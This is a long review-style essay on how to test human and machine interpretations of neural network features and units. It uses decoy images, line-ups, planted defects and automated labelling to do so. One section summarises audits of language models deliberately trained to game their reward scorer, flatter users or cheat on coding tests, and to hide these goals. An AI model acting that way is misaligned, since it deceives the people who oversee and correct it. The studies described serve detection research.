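The language model might have written poor imitations, so human raters compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where the passages came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 passages that did activate it. The sample was small, but the generated passages were evidently good enough to make their failure to activate the feature puzzling.

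One known cause is the training penalty that keeps most features inactive. If an autoencoder has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the mathematics feature may stay inactive when a passage is about algebra. Its top examples would all be about mathematics, so a reader could not learn about the exception from them. Such problems may be more common in larger autoencoders. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million.

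The 6% figure may not hold for features in general. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that often became inactive in shortened passages. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders. The study therefore provides little evidence about features that depend on a long context.

### A procedure for testing a claim

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a Pong agent that easily beat its computer-controlled opponent. Maps of what was important to the agent's decisions marked the ball and both paddles, which suggested that it was trying to hit the ball past the opponent.

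1. Write the claim down, including what kind of claim it is. Here it is a causal one: the agent uses the ball's position to return the ball, and uses the enemy's position only to aim.

2. Name a result that would refute it, before running anything. If the enemy matters only for aiming, hiding it might make the agent's shots worse, but the agent should still return the ball. If no result would count against the claim, it needs rewording.

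3. Test the claim on data that played no part in forming it. For the agent, this means new games. For a unit, it means inputs from its whole range of activation, including many that don't activate it, and preferably from more than one collection, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's apparent meaning could change with the source of the text. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses an explanation to predict a neuron's activation on new inputs, then scores it by the correlation between the predicted and actual values. If a unit is rarely active, the tester can sample separately from each band of activation, as Cammarata did, and then weight the results by how common each band is.

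4. Intervene. When researchers hid the enemy's paddle, the agent could no longer return the ball, so the claim failed. For a unit, the equivalent is to add or remove the supposed cause while changing as little else as possible, though the experiments with partly covered photographs show how hard it can be to predict the result. A mechanism claim calls for a change to the weights or to the units involved.

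5. Compare the claim with its rivals, using a test on which they disagree. The enemy's height on the screen is correlated with the ball's, so the agent may have learned to follow the enemy instead of the ball. But a screen without an enemy is also unfamiliar, and might have confused an agent that normally follows the ball. Keeping the enemy visible but moving it away from the ball's height would separate these explanations. If the agent follows the enemy, its paddle should go to the wrong place. If it only needs the screen to look familiar, it should still return the ball.

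## Testing the person who interprets

Measuring a reader's skill requires testing them on many images with known answers, including some images with nothing to find. One correct interpretation does not prove skill, because an untrained person can interpret an easy unit correctly or make a lucky guess.

### Two readers and 40 images

Suppose a tester mixes 20 images of units in a trained network with 20 decoys from a network with random weights. Two readers then say which images show something a network has learned.

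| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Real images called meaningful | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Decoys called meaningful | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct answers | 26 of 40 (65%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.81 |

The last row is the d′ statistic from the mammogram experiments, with real images in place of abnormal mammograms and decoys in place of normal ones:

A: d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03

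B: d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.524 + 1.282 = 1.81

Reader B finds fewer real images because B wants stronger evidence before calling an image meaningful. If B relaxed that standard enough to accept 18 real images, the second term would be 1.282 − 1.806 = −0.524, which corresponds to 30% of the decoys. B would therefore accept about six decoys, half as many as A. This calculation assumes that readers' impressions of real images and of decoys follow bell curves of equal width. Ordinary research includes no decoys, so colleagues would see only that A had interpreted 18 units and B 14, and might think A was the better reader.

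Forty images are too few to be sure that B is better. The standard error of each d′ is about 0.48, so the difference of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.68. The tester would need about 120 images of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

### Fair decoys

A d′ score depends on the decoys as well as the reader. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to a fully random network and notes that each tests something different. The table shows how some of them could serve as decoys.

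| Source of the decoys | What readers show if they can tell them from real images |
|---|---|
| The same design with random weights | Training affects what the images show |
| The trained network with one block of layers randomised | What that block learned affects the images |
| Random mixtures of a trained layer's units | Individual units differ visibly from mixtures |
| An earlier, partly trained version of the network | Later training added something visible |

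The question put to the reader has to suit the decoys. In BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction usually had something in common. A reader who calls such a set "meaningful" is therefore correct, and it would be unfair to count that answer as a false alarm. It would be fair to ask instead whether the set came from a neuron or a random direction.

Readers may also recognise decoys by an irrelevant cue. If images from the random network are slightly darker, a reader who notices this can get a high d′ without interpreting anything. The tester should make both kinds of image with the same program and settings, then check whether a simple classifier given only each image's brightness and contrast can separate them. If it can, the tester should change the decoys, but without removing differences that are relevant to the claim. For instance, features from random language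 models tend to respond to single words, and a reader who uses this cue has learned something true about training.

Testers should also choose both kinds of image at random. Picking the most attractive real images makes the test too easy, and throwing out convincing decoys hides the errors the test is supposed to measure.

### Line-ups

Statisticians use a similar test, called a line-up, to check whether a pattern in a graph could be due to chance. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) compares it to a police line-up. The graph of the real data appears at a random position among 19 graphs of simulated data that lack the pattern, and a viewer picks the one that looks most different. Buja and colleagues proposed the method in 2009, and Wickham and colleagues recommended it to designers of data graphics in 2010. A tester could hide a feature visualisation among 19 decoys in the same way.

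A viewer who sees no difference has a 1 in 20 chance, or 0.05, of picking the real image. As *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups* (2014) points out, a person can look through only so many graphs, so it isn't practical to make this probability much smaller with one viewer. Several viewers provide stronger evidence. If five people choose independently, the probability that at least three of them pick the real image by chance is

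10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.001.

People who see the same 20 images don't choose independently, however. If the real image happens to look the oddest, most viewers will pick it even if it has no real pattern. Five viewers with identical taste would always agree, so the probability that all five were right by chance would be 0.05, the same as for one viewer. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014), in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, give an example in which 12 of 72 viewers picked out a graph of the 2012 US election results from 19 graphs simulated from polls. The probability of this happening by chance is about 0.0002 if the viewers are treated as independent, but 0.0077 after correcting for the shared graphs. Giving each viewer different decoys would reduce the problem but not remove it, because everyone would still judge the same real image.

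*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) sets out two further conditions. The tester must decide in advance how to generate the null graphs, and the viewer must not have seen the real graph. The second condition is hard to meet with experienced readers of InceptionV1, who may recognise well-known units from published figures. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) warns against giving the real data its own colour, because viewers could then pick it out without noticing any pattern.

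One line-up is a weak test of a viewer's skill, because success also depends on how strong the pattern is. To compare viewers, a tester would give them all the same long series of line-ups. Majumder and colleagues analysed ten experiments with 2,321 online participants and found that individual skill varied substantially. The difficulty of the line-up mattered far more than age, education or country. On a line-up of average difficulty, for example, their model predicts that a young American woman would pick the real graph 38% of the time if she had a graduate degree and 34% if she had only finished high school.

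In three of the experiments, each person judged ten line-ups of the same type. People got faster but hardly more accurate, and only one experiment showed some sign of a gain in accuracy. Ten line-ups are very little practice compared with a chick sexer's training, so this result doesn't rule out that long practice would improve accuracy.

### Known defects in image networks

A tester can also plant a defect in a network and ask people to find it. The tester then knows the right answer, and the task is closer to the work that network images are supposed to help with.

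Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a network that identifies dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, the network's predictions and saliency maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Depending on the type of map, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a normal network and 1 or 2 for one trained on wrong labels.

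The participants mostly gave the network's wrong predictions as their reason, so this result may not reflect skill at reading maps. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) supports this interpretation. In that study, a program trained to do a similar task with label errors could detect the defect from the predictions alone. When the program received saliency maps, its accuracy was only 50% to 65%.

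The maps were more relevant to a network that had learned to rely on the background. Most participants noticed that these maps did not highlight what they expected, but were unsure what this meant for the network's reliability. Their median ratings were 2 or 3, and some still recommended the network.

In a later experiment, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues told half of 200 participants which kinds of misleading signal a network might rely on. About half of all participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers checked each planted defect by adding the signal to new images. They counted a network as defective if this changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

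Some participants saw saliency maps, TCAV scores (which measure how much the network relied on named concepts), or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table shows the median recommendations.

| What participants saw | Normal network, not warned | Defective network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Defective network, warned |
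|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only participants who had a warning and concept scores rejected the defective network. This is true of the ratings, but skill depends on the difference between ratings for normal and defective networks. That difference was one point for people with saliency maps, with or without a warning, and also one point for people with concept scores. The warning made the concept-score group rate both networks lower, much as Reader B is stricter than Reader A. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show small differences in discrimination.

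Some of the failures were probably due to the visualisations. All the saliency methods tended to highlight a planted tag, such as a hospital label on an X-ray, even when the network didn't rely on it. A reader who trusted such a map would wrongly reject a sound network.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a network. One made it label a picture containing a fork as a cicada, and another made it label any picture with a certain smiley face as a bullfrog. They made synthetic images with nine methods and asked 1,000 people to identify each trigger from eight options. Nine groups of 100 people each saw the images from a different method, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine.

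Guessing among the eight options would be right 12.5% of the time, and people averaged no more than 50% with any single method. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed, a score of 50% would mean that they recognised it about 43% of the time, since 0.43 + 0.57/8 ≈ 0.50. People did best when they saw images from all the methods together, but the margin was not statistically significant. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier than real debugging, where people have no list of options that includes the answer.

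### Audits of language models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The successful teams could read sparse autoencoder features, but they could also search the training data and try unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send prompts. The audit therefore shows that people with good access can find a concealed objective, but it does not show how much reading features helped them.

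Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. The team used an AI agent as the investigator instead, so they could run the same audit 16 times with each set of tools. Each of their 56 target models had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit it.

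The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. With the best tool, a second model wrote many varied texts for the target model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the target model. Sparse autoencoder features provided little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. For one set of models sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with features and 1 of 16 without, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 with each of three other tools.

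Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The agent investigating it saw features about the format of programming problems, but asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for this kind of cheating. The features were related to the right subject, so the agent was at least partly at fault.

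The scoring favoured an investigator like Reader A. The agent made ten guesses in each run and succeeded if any of them was right, so it wasn't penalised for naming nine behaviours that the model didn't have. Every target model also had a planted behaviour. Adding models with nothing planted, and counting how often the agent reported a planted behaviour in them, would show whether a tool helped the agent tell the two kinds of model apart or only made it suspect more behaviours.

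### Blinded ratings and agreement

Many images have no known correct interpretation, so researchers ask people to rate how interpretable they are. Raters may be biased if they know which images came from their own method. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues had a member of their team rate sparse autoencoder features and ordinary neurons without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from across the range of activation, not only the strongest. The features scored higher than the neurons.

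Blinding makes this a fairer comparison between features and neurons, but it doesn't measure the rater's skill. A high rating means only that an explanation seemed to fit. Müller cites research comparing two explanation methods, where the better method depended on whether researchers measured opinions or performance.

Researchers can measure agreement between several raters, usually with kappa, but kappa is a poor guide to accuracy. Two readers who learned the same wrong rule can agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) and get every answer wrong. Kappa can also be low when both readers are good. If each is right 80% of the time on questions with two equally common answers, and they make mistakes independently, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.36.

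If readers in the experiment with partly covered photographs had made their mistakes independently, their level of accuracy would have given a kappa of about 0.12, but Zimmermann and colleagues found values of up to 0.40. The extra agreement could come from easy questions that everyone got right or from shared mistakes. Kappa cannot distinguish the two, but the readers' answers can. For one unit, readers scored clearly below 50%, which suggests that many of them made the same mistake.

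### Confidence

A reader who knows which of their interpretations are doubtful can test those first. A tester can measure how well readers know this by asking for a probability with each answer and comparing the probabilities with how often the answers are right. Readers are well calibrated if they are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure.

The Brier score combines calibration and accuracy in one number. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. Suppose a reader is right 60% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure. The score is

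0.6(0.9 − 1)² + 0.4(0.9 − 0)² = 0.33.

If the same reader claimed to be 60% sure, the score would be 0.24. Someone who guessed on two-option questions and always said 50% would score 0.25 and so do better than the overconfident reader, despite getting fewer answers right. The guesser would also be perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone is not evidence of skill at reading images.

### Planted and natural defects

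Defects that researchers plant may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the output. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training may alter a small, easily read part of a language model, while a harmful tendency from ordinary training might be spread more widely.

Tests that plant defects with arbitrary triggers could also miss a real advantage of experience. Nothing about forks would lead an expert to expect a cicada, so knowing how networks usually go wrong is little help. But Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, and someone who knew that medical networks often learn such shortcuts might have suspected this.

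The objection applies most strongly to using scores on planted defects to predict success with natural ones. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest, and some tools that helped with the easier models made results worse on the harder ones. The objection applies less to comparing two groups of readers on the same defects, though one group could be better at only one kind of defect. A good test would include several kinds of planted defect, with strong and weak effects.

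Some tests don't need planted defects. The tasks with new and partly covered photographs used ordinary units, so their questions were as natural as the network and its photographs.

### An experiment on reading skill

A better experiment than the small comparison of experts and laypeople would create the practice itself. Researchers could recruit 150 people who understand the basics of neural networks but have not studied individual units, and randomly assign 50 to each of three groups:

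- The feedback group spends 20 hours interpreting units. For each one, they write down a prediction, run the network and see whether they were right. At one prediction a minute, they would make about 1,200.
- The viewing group spends the same time with the same images and also writes down predictions, but never sees the results.
- The third group gets no training.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to study thousands of units may already have been good at interpreting them. The experimenters should also test as many experienced interpretability researchers as they can recruit, although differences between them and the other groups would be harder to explain.

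Everyone would then take the same test, without feedback, on two networks that nobody had seen. One would have the same design as the training network but different weights, and the other would have a different design. The test could include 100 real images and 100 decoys, 150 questions about how strongly units respond to new photographs, and 150 about the effects of covering parts of photographs or switching off other units. The researchers should choose units at random and include photographs that activate them moderately. A separate set of networks, half of them with planted defects, would test whether readers can find defects without reporting them in sound networks. Readers should give a probability with every answer. They should also answer some questions without the image, to show how well they do using only general knowledge and guessing.

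If readers' true accuracy on one type of question varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, and they average about 80%, then 150 questions add a measurement error of about 3.3 points. With 50 people in each group, the smallest difference the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(5² + 3.3²) × √(2/50) ≈ 3.4 points.

The pattern of results would matter more than any single score.

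| Result on the new networks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The feedback group does best on both | Practice with feedback produces a skill that transfers |
| The feedback and viewing groups do equally well, and better than the untrained group | Looking at many images is enough |
| The feedback group does better only on the familiar design | They have learned about that design |
| The feedback group predicts activations better, but not the effects of changes | Their skill is limited to activation claims |
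| The feedback group accepts fewer decoys and fewer real images, with the same d′ | They have become more cautious, not more skilled |

If the three groups did equally well, the skill might not exist, or 20 hours might be too short to learn it. The experienced researchers' results would help to distinguish between these explanations. If these researchers did much better than everyone else, longer practice would be worth testing. If they did no better, and the experiment included enough of them to detect a modest advantage, it would be hard to argue that experience makes people better at reading these images.

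## Machines as readers of network features

Even well-trained readers could inspect only a small part of a large network. A sparse autoencoder for one layer of a small language model can have 65,536 features. At one minute per feature and 40 hours a week, one person would need about six months to look at them all. Proper experiments are more expensive than inspection. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, put the cost of the crowd-worker experiment on 767 image units at $12,000, or about $16 per unit. At that price, testing 65,536 features would cost about a million dollars.

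Researchers have tried to replace human readers with programs. For image networks, the program usually measures how similar images are. For language models, one model writes a label for a feature and another uses the label to predict when the feature will be active.

### Image similarity in place of judgement

Zimmermann and colleagues published more than 130,000 responses from the crowd-worker experiment, partly to help others predict which units people find easy to interpret. In their own first attempts, they used the local contrast of a unit's activation maps and how rarely the unit was active, but neither measure was meaningfully related to people's scores.

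Klindt and colleagues calculated an interpretability index for each unit by comparing images. Their program finds the five images that activate the unit most strongly, measures the similarity of each pair and averages the results. To measure similarity, it usually passes both images through another trained network and compares the activations. A unit that responds only to dog faces should get a high index, and one with both cars and cats among its top five images should get a low one.

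To check the similarity measure against people, they gave the program the crowd workers' task. It compared each of two new photographs, x₁ and x₂, with the nine reference images r₁ to r₉ that activated the unit most, and chose x₁ if

maxₖ sim(x₁, rₖ) > maxₖ sim(x₂, rₖ).

In the early layers of ResNet50, a widely used image network, these choices matched people's with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The match was worse in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues did most of their further analysis on an early layer. Like people, the program did worse when the test photographs were less extreme.

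A more basic weakness is that the index only measures whether a unit's top images look alike. As with the random directions in BERT, a direction could get a high index without having a clear meaning.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) introduced an automated score that correlates well with the human measurements, and tested its predictions in a new experiment with people. According to the accompanying web page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also reproduces the human ranking of networks. Ranking networks is easier than judging a particular unit, because errors on individual units partly cancel out in a network's average.

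Researchers hope to use such a score to train more interpretable networks. Training would optimise the networks directly for the score, so a network might learn units whose top images look alike to the program, while their weaker activations stay as hard to predict as before.

Researchers would also need to check a similarity measure against new human data before relying on it for new types of network. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports more than 15,000 responses from people about six vision transformers, a newer design of image network. General-purpose models were consistently less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labelled images.

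### Labels from language models

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, use a typical procedure for labelling and scoring the features of a language model:

1. A program runs a text collection through the model and records where each feature is active.
2. A language model called the explainer reads 15 passages that activate the feature, with the active words marked, and writes a one-sentence label.
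3. Another language model, the judge, reads the label and 15 new passages, and lists the passages that should activate the feature.
4. The share of correct predictions is the feature's score.

In one example, the label describes words for round or circular shapes. The new passages include one about a crater's circular structure and another about the eleventh round of a sports competition, so the judge has to decide whether the label covers this sense of "round".

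This is a forward prediction task, and its difficulty depends on the new passages. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the judge saw ten of the feature's strongest examples and 15 random ones. Like other tests that rely on a feature's strongest examples, this one would often fail to show that a label was too broad.

Some explainers can leave a feature unlabelled. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer reads a feature's top ten sentences and marks the feature "unlabelable" if they share no clear theme. This should reduce the number of invented patterns, but it helps little with random directions, because their top sentences often share a real theme.

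### Comparisons with people

To test whether the language model GPT-5-mini could replace people, Jin and colleagues asked three annotators to act as both explainer and judge. Each made 450 predictions across 30 features. On average, their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between human and model scores for the features was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the annotator.

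These figures are compatible. Scores averaged about 92% for the two kinds of autoencoder compared, so most features probably scored close to the maximum. With 15 passages per feature, one different prediction changes a score by almost seven points, which can reorder features with similar scores. The model therefore seems a good substitute for people when estimating an average, but a less reliable one when ranking individual features.

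The match rate also suggests that people and the model made many of the same mistakes. If the 30 features were typical, the model was wrong on about 8% of predictions. People disagreed with it on only 2.7%, so both were wrong on at least 5%, or about two-thirds of the model's errors. Both had seen the same examples, which may have misled them in the same way.

Attribution graphs take people much longer to annotate. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and sort the descriptions into named groups, for about five cents per small graph. They compared the results with groups people had made for 15 graphs. A language model read a summary of each group, then tried to identify which one of ten features belonged to it and which five of ten passages activated its features.

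| Who grouped the features | Correct feature | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Machine, given the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Machine, given all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

People and the machine did about equally well on passages. The machine did much better on features, but that result is less impressive because the machine had formed its groups from the same kind of description that the test used. People may also group features by their position in the graph or their influence on one another, which the machine ignored. The wrong options came from features that nobody had grouped, so the machine probably also made its own test easier by grouping nearly every relevant feature.

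Their test on the model itself is more convincing. The machine found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. On arithmetic questions, however, the machine's labels were too coarse to show structure that researchers already knew about.

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) studied features from a medical search system. Five medical experts read machine-written labels and rated how likely each feature was to be active on a given passage. Their average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the correct answers and classified 27 of 30 passages correctly. A language model doing the same task reached only 0.44, but on a much wider range of features. The experts' 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability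 scores, and averaging five ratings removes some individual errors. The two correlations therefore can't show whether experts or machines predict better.

The language model did almost exactly as well with a list of characteristic words chosen by a formula based on word frequency. Many of these features may correspond to a few words and need little interpretation.

### Agreement, scores and faithfulness

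Agreement with people, a high automated score and faithfulness to the network are three different things. An interpretation can have one without the others.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent that designs experiments to explain parts of a language model. They tested it on six tasks that experts had already explained in published work, and it seemed competitive with the experts. But the agent's underlying model showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, and could guess others from superficial cues. A model that read a fixed set of results in one pass did about as well as the agent, which ran its own experiments.

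Some of the experts' explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head as focusing on the previous word, or token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 new passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head accurately could score lower for disagreeing with the experts. The team therefore proposes testing whether parts of the model can replace one another, which doesn't rely on human explanations.

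An automated score can also be high when a feature doesn't respond as its label suggests. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was plain or striped. If some features represent striped bellies, at least one should become active when the stripes appear. Larger autoencoders had features that matched people's annotations better, but these features tended to respond less reliably to such changes.

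Even an accurate label based on the passages that activate a feature supports claims only about what activates it, not about how it affects the model's output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an agent to describe separately what activates a feature and which words the model becomes more likely to produce when the feature is amplified. Both descriptions passed the tests for 215 features, and the two differed in meaning for 70.7% of them. One feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu. Another responds to the word "progress" but promotes British forms such as "whilst".

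A machine's score may not predict what helps people. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) compared how well people and a network recognised facial expressions when most of the picture was hidden. The choice of interpretability method clearly affected people's accuracy but had less effect on the network's. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) argues for building interpretability tools for AI agents, but concedes that it is unclear how well tests run by language models measure what people can understand.

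### Human errors in machine readers

Learning from selected examples is a problem for machine readers as well as human ones. In the example about round shapes, the strongest activation in each of the explainer's 15 passages was between 40.75 and 55.5. The only weaker activation marked was 16.75, for "cylindrical", so the explainer had very little information about what activates the feature weakly.

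Machines and human experts probably also share the habit of giving labels that are plausible but too general. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that human experts had labelled. The experts used only 235 different labels, and they labelled 101 of the features "plural nouns". That label may be correct for each feature, but it doesn't distinguish the 101 features from one another. The usual test wouldn't reveal this problem, because the judge considers one feature at a time.

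The usual procedure also doesn't intervene on the network, though it could. Liu and colleagues' agent, for example, amplifies features, and it writes passages just outside a label's scope to check that they don't activate the feature. It can revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds and keeps the best result, so its final scores are probably somewhat inflated. More tools don't guarantee better answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work in which activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations in ordinary language, didn't clearly help agents.

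If one model writes every label, it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A second model can catch some of these mistakes. When Liu and colleagues rescored their agent's work with a different model, the two models agreed on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions about outputs and 80.4% of those about how a feature's inputs and outputs were connected. In a sample of 40 features, two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders agreed with at least 92.5% of the agent's decisions about these connections, without knowing its scores. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

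Machines avoid some human limitations. Patel and colleagues' machine annotated 1,000 graphs, far more than a person could reasonably read, which shows that automation can reduce the problem of small samples. A program can also record every guess, including the failures, although researchers still have to publish them. Not getting tired is plausibly another advantage, since Cammarata had trouble with afterimages after sorting hundreds of curves, but none of these comparisons measured fatigue.

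### Work that remains for people

The case for people as a source of hypotheses rests mostly on past discoveries, such as high-low frequency detectors. Machines can propose hypotheses too, and Haklay and colleagues' agent produced three to five in every round. But the agent worked on tasks that people had already analysed, so the experiment can't show whether it would have thought of a new category.

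People may also be better at noticing things that no measure was built to find, but the evidence is thin. Patel and colleagues had a language model rate their 1,000 graphs for interest, using human-written criteria. People reviewed ten of them and found two interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active although the prompt mentioned only a highway that "begins to follow the North". The model being studied then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. The filter was useful, but nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, so it is unknown what the filter missed. The arithmetic graphs are a clearer case of people knowing about structure that the machine's labels didn't show.

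Human auditing has the most direct support. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 sorted features into types, such as semantic and syntactic, and two graduate students checked 500 features per layer. They disagreed with 14% of GPT-4's decisions overall and relabelled 11% of the features it had called semantic. This shows that people can find labels they would change, but it doesn't show that the changes made the labels more faithful.

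Auditing also remains practical as networks grow. If 14% of the labels in a random sample of 500 are wrong, the true error rate is probably within about three percentage points of that, whether the autoencoder has 10,000 features or a million. To check a label, though, the auditor has to test it on the network instead of rereading the feature's top passages.
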